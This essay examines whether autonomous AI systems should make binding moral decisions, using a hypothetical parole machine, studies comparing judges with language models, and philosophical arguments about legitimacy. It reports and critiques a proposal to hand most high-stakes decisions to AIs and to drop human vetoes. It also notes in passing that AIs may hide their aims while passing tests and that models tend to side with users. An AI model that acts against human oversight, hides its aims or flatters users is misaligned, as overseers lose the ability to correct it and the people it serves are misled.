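# Should autonomous AI systems make binding moral decisions?

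## Binding moral decisions, legitimacy and the argument for a ban

Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether autonomous AI systems should make binding moral decisions. These are decisions that settle, on moral grounds, what happens to a person, such as whether a prisoner goes free, who gets a scarce treatment, or whether a weapon fires. Some think that if a system decides better than people do, people should let it decide. Others think that certain decisions belong to humans however good the machines become, and some of them want the law to ban machines from making them.

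### Advice, fixed rules and binding decisions

A *binding decision* changes a person's rights, duties or exposure to force and takes effect without anyone else having to adopt it. A *moral decision* depends on what people owe someone or what would be right, and not only on facts or fixed rules. A decision can easily be one without being the other. For example, a camera that automatically fines speeding drivers makes binding decisions with very little moral content. A hospital ethics committee faces a moral question when it advises on ending a patient's treatment, but nobody has to follow its advice. An *autonomous system* is one whose output takes effect without a human judging the individual case. Autonomy in this sense does not require free will, and even a very short program can have it.

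Many programs that people describe as making decisions only give advice. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor described MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for hospital patients. The physician entered laboratory results, then information about the patient's allergies and kidney and liver function, and the program applied more than 200 if-then rules to the answers. It could also explain how it had reached a conclusion. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. A physician still had to prescribe any drug before a patient received it.

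A computer can also carry out a fixed rule. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only identified the 20% of staff with the least seniority. Managers chose the size of the cut and the seniority rule, so they made any moral decision involved, even if the dismissal letters were then sent automatically.

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, draws a similar line between "original" decisions, which take independent thinking, and "derivative" ones, which implement a decision already made. A sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and the referee makes derivative ones when applying them. In her medical example, a nurse follows the hospital's guidelines and gives low priority to a young woman with chest pain, who has a heart attack while she waits. If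 the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible. Alrawashdeh admits that the line is often blurry, and her classification of judges' decisions as derivative is an example. A judge imposing a mandatory sentence is close to a referee, but one who has to weigh mercy against deterrence is not. Any law that singles out "moral" decisions will have to cover the cases in between.

### The parole case

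A hypothetical parole system, with invented figures, illustrates a decision that is both moral and binding. A prison system holds 10,000 parole hearings a year. Its human board decides wrongly in 10% of them, or 1,000, by releasing people it should have kept or keeping people it should have released. A machine that reads the same files decides wrongly in 7%, or 700. The state hands the hearings over to the machine, whose output then determines whether each prisoner is released, with no official reviewing the individual case.

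Part of the machine's task is to predict whether someone released from prison will commit another crime. But a parole decision also involves judging how much risk the public should bear for one person's freedom, and perhaps whether remorse should count. Data about reoffending can't answer those questions. The example therefore works only if everyone involved agrees on which decisions were wrong, and such agreement is rare in real hearings.

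The machine makes 300 fewer mistakes a year than the board, but its 700 mistakes may include cases the board would have decided correctly. If none of them overlapped with the board's 1,000, switching to the machine would correct 1,000 decisions and introduce 700 new mistakes.

### Correct, legitimate and accepted

*Legitimacy* is the right to decide for others. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) criticize writers on automated decisions for confusing it with accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They illustrate the difference by asking why Magistrate Smith may set bail conditions and Joe may not. Joe may be wiser than Smith, and may even set better conditions, but his ruling binds nobody. Smith's ruling stands even if it is a poor one, at least until a higher court overturns it.

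Public acceptance of a power does not show that the power is justified. The sociologist Max Weber treated a regime as legitimate when its participants believe in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls this the descriptive concept of legitimacy and distinguishes it from the normative concept, which concerns whether the power is justified. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the public can be mistaken about legitimacy, as it was about Enron and Volkswagen before their misconduct came out. They expect more such mistakes with automated systems because people stop questioning what they deal with every day, computers seem objective, and the firms that own the systems often keep their workings secret. A survey in which most voters approved of the parole machine would therefore establish its *perceived legitimacy*, but not whether its power is justified.

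Philosophers disagree about how far legitimacy and correctness can separate. For John Rawls, a state can be legitimate and still unjust, but a just state is always legitimate. Philip Pettit separates the two further; for him, a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way has no legitimacy. Joseph Raz ties them closely together. On his *service conception*, an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, better than they would by relying on their own judgment. If Raz is right, a decision-maker's track record is part of what gives it the right to decide. That can be true even if legitimacy is defined as something other than correctness, but somebody then has to argue for the connection.

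Stone and Mittelstadt, borrowing from the philosopher Seth Lazar, separate three questions about any power: who holds it, how they exercise it, and for what ends. The case for a ban is mostly about who holds it. But Stone and Mittelstadt take legitimacy to be a relation between people, those who wield power through a system and those subject to it. When American courts began using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for pretrial detention, the company behind it, Northpointe, gained influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. By that reasoning, the ministry and its supplier are the deciders in the parole case, and the machine is their instrument. Most advocates of a ban speak as if the machine itself were the decider. If it is, the usual tests of legitimacy may not fit. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that standards developed for human government apply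 with somewhat less force to algorithmic deciders, so anyone who thinks such deciders are illegitimate has to find new grounds for saying so.

### Agents, patients and subjects

Several of those grounds depend on what kind of being makes the decision. A *moral agent* can act for moral reasons, and others can hold it responsible for what it does. Alrawashdeh explains responsibility using the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that holding someone responsible means having attitudes such as resentment or gratitude towards them. Resentment can be appropriate when a person punches you, but not when your cat bites you.

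The cat is nevertheless a *moral patient* on most views, meaning a being that one can wrong or harm in a way that matters for its own sake. So is a newborn baby. A *moral subject* is both agent and patient, so it judges and also has something at stake. Ordinary adults are moral subjects, which is why the distinction seldom comes up when humans judge humans. It comes up with machines because one can at least imagine a machine that weighs moral reasons competently but for which nothing can go well or badly.

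### Weizenbaum's objection and Moor's reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966. It imitated some of a therapist's conversation, and its users' readiness to believe it was intelligent disturbed him. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers should not be given some tasks even if they can do them. He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily" on grounds that nobody ought to accept (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). The book distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is computation that a programmer can in the end write down, while choosing takes judgment, which can include emotion and other non-mathematical factors.

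Weizenbaum's point was that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence stays alien to a certain range of human affairs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote a hostile review that took him to be saying roughly that computers are stupid. Weizenbaum (1976) answered in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. Their test case was psychotherapy by machine, which McCarthy saw no objection to if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that patients in a machine's care would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and he did not think anyone could properly call that a cure.

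Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on MYCIN, summarized the book as an informal argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976). The argument is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; that computers can never fully understand human problems, because parts of human experience cannot be put into language; and that it is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that need understanding and empathy. Buchanan was not persuaded. He noted that we sometimes want to treat people as anonymous, as in voting, and that someone who took the view to its extreme would have to prefer the worst human decision-maker to the best program there will ever be. He preferred programs that can show their reasoning, used by managers who understand it and are willing to override it.

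Weizenbaum's wording leaves it unclear whether the prohibition is meant to be permanent. "Always and necessarily" sounds permanent, but he ends the same passage by saying that people "ought not now" to give computers work that calls for wisdom, since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise. A prohibition based on that second reason would lapse once somebody built a wise computer. Present-day arguments for a ban are often unclear on the same point.

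Three years after the book, Moor replied by separating the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may be able to make the decisions of an American president, but only one at a time has the power, and people can give power to a computer much as voters give it to a president. He held that a computer's ability is essentially an empirical matter. Where the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, a record of right and wrong decisions is enough to judge it. Where they are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, one has to look at the reasons given for the decision. Judicial decisions are of the second kind, and Moor could conceive of a computer that justified its rulings with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice. This might never happen, but Weizenbaum had not shown that it could not. Moor also argued that computers could decide well despite being outsiders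 to human life, since a machine that never catches an infection may still be very good at deciding how to treat one.

Competence does not settle everything for Moor, because there remains the matter of what people value. He tried out three general limits and rejected each:

- *Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.* But a computer might save many lives by taking over certain medical decisions.
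- *Computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently.* But some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a loss of quality.
- *Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override.* But suppose that computers drive cars safely and the accident rate soars whenever people take the wheel.

He kept only one limit, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which come first. People judge every other decision by those norms, and they want computers to work for human ends. He also thought that humans have a continuing responsibility to check a computer's competence and to ask why it should decide at all, since nobody can sue a computer.

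Under Moor's limit, humans would decide how much weight public safety gets against liberty in parole cases, and the machine would decide each hearing on those terms. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can divide the work this way, because values are intertwined with computer decision making itself. For example, no legislature will have said exactly how to weigh a prisoner's late remorse against a bad disciplinary record, so whoever decides the case also partly decides the priority between values. I doubt that anyone could defend Moor's limit for parole without much more argument.

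Moor later sorted ethical agents into four kinds, in a scheme that Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, dates to the year before. The examples come from Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009):

- **Ethical impact agents** have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount.
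- **Explicit ethical agents** identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict.
- **Full ethical agents** also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity for thoughts that are about something. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor uses "agent" much more loosely than it is used in "moral agent", so even a watch qualifies. Only full ethical agents are clearly moral agents in the stricter sense. Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, and much of the later dispute is about whether an explicit agent that is not a full one could be fit to judge people. He did not think competence would be enough to justify leaving a decision to a machine, since a woman could justifiably prefer to choose her next meal herself even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose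 it.

### The ban argument

The modern case for prohibition has four steps.

1. A binding moral decision is legitimate only if the decider meets some condition beyond accuracy.
2. AI systems do not meet that condition.
3. Neither better outcomes nor a human signature makes up for this.
4. So the law should prohibit such systems, and not merely regulate them.

Someone who argues this way can accept every figure in the parole case and would still object even if the machine's error rate fell from 7% to 1%, because the objection isn't about errors. Having an official sign each release order without reading the file wouldn't resolve it either. Defenders of human oversight usually want more than a signature. They want *meaningful human control*, which is enough human involvement for an outcome to reflect human reasons and for others to trace it to a responsible person. People disagree about how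 much involvement that takes.

The last step, from "illegitimate" to "prohibited", does not follow from the first three without a further reason why the law should not try to repair the defect. A regulator could let the parole machine run but require audits, a limit on errors and a right of appeal, whereas a ban would shut it down however well it performed. Stone and Mittelstadt expect abolition to be the better course in many cases, but they also look for ways automated systems could become legitimate.

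Everything else depends on what the condition in the first step is. There are five main candidates:

- **Capacity for moral judgment.** The decider must grasp moral reasons and act on them, and not merely produce the answers that such reasons would support.
- **Exposure to the same rules.** The decider must live under the rules it applies to others. A demanding version is *role-reversibility*, the condition that judge and judged could have been in each other's place under the same rules.
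- **Ability to bear consequences.** The decider must be able to answer for a wrong decision and to suffer for it. The worry behind this one is the *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone should answer though no one meets the conditions for being responsible.
- **Ability to show respect.** The decider must be capable of *recognition respect*, which means giving proper weight, in deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person.
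- **Authorisation by those governed.** The people under the decider's power, or their representatives, must have given it that power in the right way.

The first four concern what the decider is or its relationship to the person it judges, while authorisation depends on what other people have done. An advocate of the ban needs only one of the five to be a genuine requirement that machines fail and the human parole board meets. If the board failed it too, the same argument would justify abolishing the board.

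## The argument that machines would decide better

Supporters of machine deciders can dispute the first step of the ban argument, which is that a right to decide requires more than accuracy. In the parole case, keeping the human board results in 300 extra wrong decisions every year, and the board's defenders have to explain to the people harmed why it mattered so much who decided. Raz's service conception turns this complaint into a theory of authority.

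### Raz's test and the parole machine

According to the *normal justification thesis*, the central part of the theory, someone normally has authority over another person if that person would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating the other's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives taxes as an example. People already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a tax authority helps them do it by setting up a fair and efficient system. Its directive then replaces each person's own calculation rather than adding one more thing to weigh.

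Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out two further conditions. Under the *dependence condition*, the authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Under the *independence condition*, acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. This protects choices that are valuable partly because the person makes them. For example, a team of government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but it is still better that he chooses.

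In the parole case, the thesis works best for the officials. Board members have a duty to release the prisoners who should go free and to keep the others in prison. They get 10% of cases wrong on their own judgment and would get 7% wrong by following the machine, so on Raz's test the machine has authority over them. The authority is piecemeal, though, because an exceptionally good board member who errs in only 5% of cases would have no reason to defer. Raz also thinks that people may override an authority when its mistake is clear, for example if the machine has confused two prisoners with the same name. But when the system is autonomous, nobody looks at the file to notice such a mistake.

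Showing that the machine has authority over the prisoner is harder. The error rates compare the machine with the board, whereas Raz's test, the normal justification thesis, would compare it with the prisoner's own judgment about whether she should stay. She may well be a poor judge of that, but she isn't choosing whether to follow a directive, because the prison holds her whether or not she accepts the decision. The thesis explains when a directive creates a duty, but a state must also justify using force on people who reject that duty.

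The independence condition doesn't help the prisoner much at the hearing, because she does not decide on her own release under either arrangement. It would matter if the machine also set her parole conditions, which often restrict where people live and whom they may see. Even if a machine or a human board could choose her friends better than she could, that would not give it authority over the choice.

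Someone could apply the condition to a whole community instead. Perhaps citizens have an interest in working out for themselves how much risk to bear for a prisoner's freedom, even if they make more mistakes that way. Making fewer errors would then not be enough to give a machine authority over the moral part of the decision, though it could still predict reoffending. But Kirby explains the condition through individual autonomy, the idea that people partly create their own moral world through their choices. Extending it to a community needs a further argument, because citizens would get the benefit of deciding for themselves while prisoners bore many of the mistakes.

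Raz's theory also requires more of the machine than a good score. In a 2006 passage that Kirby quotes, Raz says that the legitimacy of an authority "must be knowable to its subjects", which means that an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would establish it. A 7% error rate would not be enough if it were secret. Kirby finds other parts of Raz's work that suggest the opposite, that authority can hold whether or not its subjects can believe in it, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticizes the whole theory on the basis of the knowability requirement. A machine would also fail Raz's dependence condition if it got the right answers from correlations without weighing any reasons. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) lists the capacity to know moral reasons and to act in accordance with them among the capacities Raz requires of an authority.

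Critics think the theory confuses having a reason to follow someone with that person's right to give orders. Stephen Darwall's example is a financial adviser whose client would do better by following her instructions. The client would be foolish to ignore her, but he isn't accountable to her if he does. Thomas Christiano imagines that the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George is so incompetent that he can best slow production by taking the job and following their orders. Under the normal justification thesis, the Nazis seem to have authority over him, which is hard to believe.

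Raz replies to Darwall that he meant only to explain when a directive creates a duty, which doesn't require that anybody has a right to obedience. This may save his theory, but it is less useful to supporters of the parole machine, who need to show that the machine may decide for others. Nathan Adams would add that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognize the responsibility that comes with its power. If he is right, accuracy is necessary for the machine's authority but far from sufficient.

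### Judges and language models on the same cases

Critics of human judges usually complain that they treat similar cases differently and let irrelevant facts sway them. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated an algorithm for bail decisions and estimated that it could have jailed far fewer defendants with no rise in crime. The algorithm only predicted what defendants would do. Researchers have since had language models decide whole cases and write reasons for their decisions.

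In *Judge AI* (2026, first released in January 2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments by Spamann and Klöhn. The case came from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether he was guilty only if he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Half the participants received a precedent saying that this was necessary, which favored reversing the conviction, and half received one saying that it was not. The experimenters also described the defendant either as a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or as someone who ridiculed the tribunal.

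GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant 25 times. It was about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when precedent favored reversal, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. Precedent had no significant effect on the judges, but they were about 35 points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unpleasant defendant. The gap was widest when the defendant was sympathetic and precedent favored conviction, with GPT-4o upholding the conviction every time and the judges in about 40% of cases. Three judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own ruling, which GPT-4o never did.

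The comparison warrants caution because the sample was only 31 judges, who had just an hour. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. GPT-4o also worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the originals were too long for it. Its 100 runs are not equivalent to decisions by 100 different judges, since they show how consistent one model is but cannot reveal a mistake it makes every time.

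Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then repeated an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges a more ordinary case. A woman suffers $750,000 worth of pain and other non-economic harm in a car accident. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a vaguer standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

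By the experimenters' answer key, GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs and the judges in 52% of cases. The other models varied widely:

| Decider | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' departures from the answer key followed a pattern, even though their 52% score is close to chance. Only 31% of them applied the Kansas cap, while the answer key called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. They also doubt that all of these departures were errors, since South Dakota's standard arguably lets a judge look beyond where the parties live. If some were not errors, the gap between judges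 and models is smaller than it seems.

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule. It may have always applied the law of the state where the parties lived. A test using only South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score even though it was ignoring the governing law.

These experiments support the claim that when the law gives an answer, the best models find it more reliably than judges working alone under time pressure, and that a party's character doesn't affect the models' decisions. The experiments don't show that models would make good parole decisions. Ignoring remorse was correct in the war crimes appeal because remorse after the fact had little to do with guilt, but remorse may be what a parole hearing should consider. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should be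 too, its decisions still showed no sympathy effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared. Posner thinks models are unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture he gave in April 2026.

### A right to an automated decision

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues for a right to demand automation and a duty to deploy it wherever it outperforms human action. Under her proposal, the law would sometimes even prohibit human intervention.

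Lobel thinks that lawmakers hold AI to a double standard, listing its risks in absolute terms and seldom asking how well the people it would replace perform. She would compare AI and people on present performance, how many people each can serve, opacity, how easily others can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. The comparison does not always favor people, even on opacity. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it had evidently influenced them.

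Lobel's best example is aviation. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on, so pilots give up the controls where the margin is smallest. But everyone in aviation shares the goal of avoiding collisions. Lobel describes the case for mandates in terms of "agreed upon goals", and a parole system has few of those beyond preventing serious crime. She also claims that risk scores such as COMPAS reduce overall racial bias in criminal justice, but she gives no figures and acknowledges the debate about bias in the scores themselves.

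It is also unclear who would hold the right. A prisoner at a hearing wants to be released, so an accurate decision helps her only if it goes her way. If prisoners could choose between the machine and the board, they would try to pick whichever was more lenient towards people like them. If the state instead had a duty to use the better decider, this problem would not arise, but the prisoner would have no choice.

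Consistency is one of the main attractions of automation, but it is a drawback when the decider is wrong. Human boards make scattered mistakes, so a prisoner whom tired members refuse this year may do better with others next year. A machine that misreads one type of disciplinary record will refuse everyone who has one, at every hearing, until somebody finds the fault. Seven hundred such mistakes could be worse than 1,000 scattered ones, because the same people would bear them repeatedly.

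### Handing over to morally reflective AIs

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes much further than Lobel, arguing that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that study moral questions and revise their values as they learn. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. In a later interview with Forethought, he discussed several forms this could take, including elected AI representatives and political rights for digital minds.

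He expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution wasn't aimed at making humans compassionate or honorable, but developers can build AIs with moral aims in mind, so he sees much less of a limit on how virtuous AIs could become. He thinks he would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough for the job. Superintelligent AIs would also be better at hard factual questions, such as how to contain new technological threats. People may also be too slow to make decisions when technology is changing very rapidly.

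The argument from speed is weak for parole, where a hearing can wait a week. The argument from virtue does apply, but it is mostly about what developers could achieve in principle. Companies train their models to be friendly in conversation, so that friendliness is weak evidence of what a model would do with power over people. Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this point and says that nobody should hand over power until they are reasonably confident that developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AIs to have the aims their developers intend.

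He argues against keeping humans in charge with AIs as advisers, comparing this to giving a rank amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If the AI is the better judge, most of the vetoes will be mistakes. He adds that people are most likely to reject advice where they are most badly wrong. They already ignore the suffering of wild animals, he says, and many who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it. A past society with an AI adviser would have corrected some of its errors but probably kept the ones it was most attached to.

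The second argument is stronger, but it creates a difficulty for his proposal, because an AI that had discovered an unwelcome moral truth would recommend things people find repugnant, and so would an AI whose values had gone wrong. An amateur can see who won a chess game, but people would need some way to tell these two AIs apart before giving up the veto over moral decisions. Bentham's Bulldog would first establish that the AIs are good at philosophy and then trust them, even on whether moral truths exist. He also thinks that better decisions could outweigh the loss of human control, though that depends partly on whether people can authorize a machine to rule them.

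So his case depends on checking for six things before a handoff: alignment, philosophical aptitude, no lock-in of the AIs' present values, coherence, sufficient intelligence, and a record of good decisions in tests. For the parole machine, the most pressing question these raise is whether anyone can measure how well it judges.

### Being rated wise, matching a verdict and judging correctly

Researchers have measured moral judgment in AI systems in several ways, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans in 2025 to rate ethical advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This shows that people find the model's advice convincing. A parole system that wrote gracious, well-argued refusals could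 score highly on the same scale even if it refused the wrong people.

Experiments that vary the wording of a question have given less favorable results. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, also in 2025, compared several models with a representative American sample on the same dilemmas. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did, and most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse the decision. A parole machine with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether a man should go free and when asked whether he should stay in prison.

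van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The 129,156 judgments came from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all of which have newer successors. In 37.9% of the dilemmas the verdict survived superficial changes to the text but flipped when the point of view changed. Most of the instability was in morally ambiguous cases. A parole file is also a story that somebody tells, and a prisoner's lawyer and a prison officer would tell it differently.

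Instability of this kind reveals errors without anyone having to agree on the right answers. Suppose the parole machine reversed its decision in 20% of cases when a clerk retold the same facts from another point of view. In each of those cases one of the two decisions must be wrong, so across both versions at least 10% of its decisions would be wrong, which already matches the human board's error rate. The calculation assumes that the retelling leaves out nothing relevant. This is harder to ensure with real stories, because a change of narrator can change what a reader reasonably infers.

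Stability doesn't show that a system is right. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an attempt to make a model more decisive by training it on moral arguments that it scored itself. After training, the model's verdicts were more stable when material was reordered, and the share of its advice that was indirect or hedged fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But its rate of siding morally with whoever was asking stayed at about 45%, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, rising from 5.2% to 7.5% of cases. A parole machine trained this way would sound more confident but be no better at resisting a slanted case file.

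The most optimistic recent result comes from *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which reexamined MoReBench, a test in which professional philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover. Leading models had missed many of these points in their free-form answers. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison unfair because no single essay covers everything, so they asked the models to write lists too. On a sample of 100 cases, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers had included. The models' free-form answers had scored between 68% and 72% on the same cases.

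The models also raised many points that the philosophers had left out. In a comparison of 11 models on 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. According to their analysis, 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the test's requirement that the points be general, and rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

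This is good evidence that current models can identify what matters in a moral problem, but much weaker evidence that they can decide one. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, captured 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its free-form answers scored far lower (53.5% against 71.9%). If a small model does this well, listing considerations is probably the easy part of deciding. Someone deciding on parole must also judge how much a prisoner's late remorse counts against a violent record, and two people with identical lists could disagree about that in every case.

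The parole argument depends on the machine judging correctly, which is the hardest of these things to measure. Matching a verdict shows correctness only if the verdict was right, and the South Dakota cases show how uncertain that can be even in law, which has statutes and precedents to consult. Parole officials can check whether the people they released committed new crimes, but they can't observe what the people they refused would have done outside. No later event reveals whether the risk was worth taking for someone's freedom. Researchers can test a system on clear cases, where nearly everyone agrees, and look for reversals in the others. A system that passed both tests would be a serious candidate, but nobody could calculate its moral error rate as a figure like 7%.

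### Which preconditions current systems meet

Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs whose preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, and he acknowledges that current systems fail this coherence condition. GPT-5 gave the same answer in every run of each version of the car accident case, so some models are very consistent when the law determines the answer. The evidence suggests that models are less consistent on moral questions, though most of it comes from older models.

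AIs partly meet the condition of philosophical aptitude, since Zhu and Lazar's results show that they recognize most of the relevant considerations. But Bentham's Bulldog also asks that AIs be genuinely interested in moral truth and sometimes hold views that people don't. He suggests surveying professional philosophers about whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Such a survey would again measure how wise the AIs seem, although philosophers are presumably more demanding judges than newspaper readers.

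On alignment, he wants strong evidence that AIs have no hidden aims, either from good behavior when they have a real chance to misbehave or from research on the models' internal workings. He writes as though nobody has that evidence yet. Tests of moral reasoning cannot provide it, because a system with hidden aims could pass them all. He also reports that models already express more concern about lock-in than most humans do, which is encouraging but reflects only their answers to questions.

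The no-lock-in condition also causes a problem for parole. An AI that keeps revising its values might judge remorse by one standard in March and another in September, and a prisoner refused in March could reasonably object. Legislatures change standards too, but they do it in public, and the change applies to everyone from a set date. A reflective AI might be suited to advising on the standard but not to deciding hearings under it.

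How much intelligence an AI needs depends on the decision. Bentham's Bulldog would let AIs only slightly smarter than people make some important decisions, but would wait for "immense cognitive superiority" before handing over most of them. Judging by the legal experiments, the best current models can probably read a parole file and apply the written rules as well as a board can, but they don't meet his standard for taking over most important decisions.

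The testing condition is further from being met. He wants AIs to prove themselves on low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then advise on high-stakes ones for a period before taking over. According to Posner and Saran, some judges and arbitrators already use language models, but no court had used one as a judge, so they had no real rulings to study. A state could start building such a record by having the machine make recommendations alongside the parole board for several years. It would learn a lot about prisoners the board released against the machine's advice, but very little about those the machine would have freed and the board refused.

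## Whether a machine can make a moral judgment at all

Some critics think a machine's output is never a moral judgment, however often it matches the right answer, so even a long record of good recommendations would not satisfy them. They accept the first of the five candidate conditions, that only a decider capable of moral judgment can legitimately make a binding moral decision. On their view, the parole machine judges nobody. Its output matches a good judge's decision for 9,300 prisoners each year, and its 7% error rate measures only how often the two differ.

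Four versions of this argument have the same structure: moral judgment requires some property, machines lack that property, and therefore machines cannot make moral judgments.

1. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. A moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. Machines do not have lives of that kind, so they can neither face a dilemma nor speak about one with authority.
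2. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. No set of rules can fully capture moral judgment, and a machine has only its rules. Acting well also means acting for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do.
3. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, separated *reckoning*, the calculation at which computers excel, from *judgment*, which takes commitment to the world and care about getting it right. Machines care about nothing, so they only reckon.
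4. Jesús Torrecilla Pinero, in *Foundations for a Critique of Processual Reason* (2026), treats moral judgment as something only a person can do. A machine is a thing, so nobody can delegate a moral decision to it.

### Whose problem a parole hearing is

Sparrow's main example is Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, but not to think the same of Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, or Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about a noisy engine. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, and if the app got it wrong, he could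 tell himself that he wasn't at fault, whereas Adam couldn't because any remorse would be about his own decision.

Sparrow accepts that moral questions have right and wrong answers, but he thinks a person's character is part of how well they answer. Following Gaita, he treats sentimentality and meanness in moral thinking as forms of error, not causes of it. The value of moral advice also depends on who gives it, since a sentence that is profound from someone who has lived through a dilemma may be banal on a tea towel. In his view, a machine has no past that could show it understands what is at stake, and no face or voice that would help people tell a wise machine from a foolish one. People also cannot make sense of the idea that guilt has blighted a machine's life. Sparrow says this will hold "for the foreseeable future", then admits that he struggles to imagine it ever changing. He suspects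 that if a machine did convince us of its remorse, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

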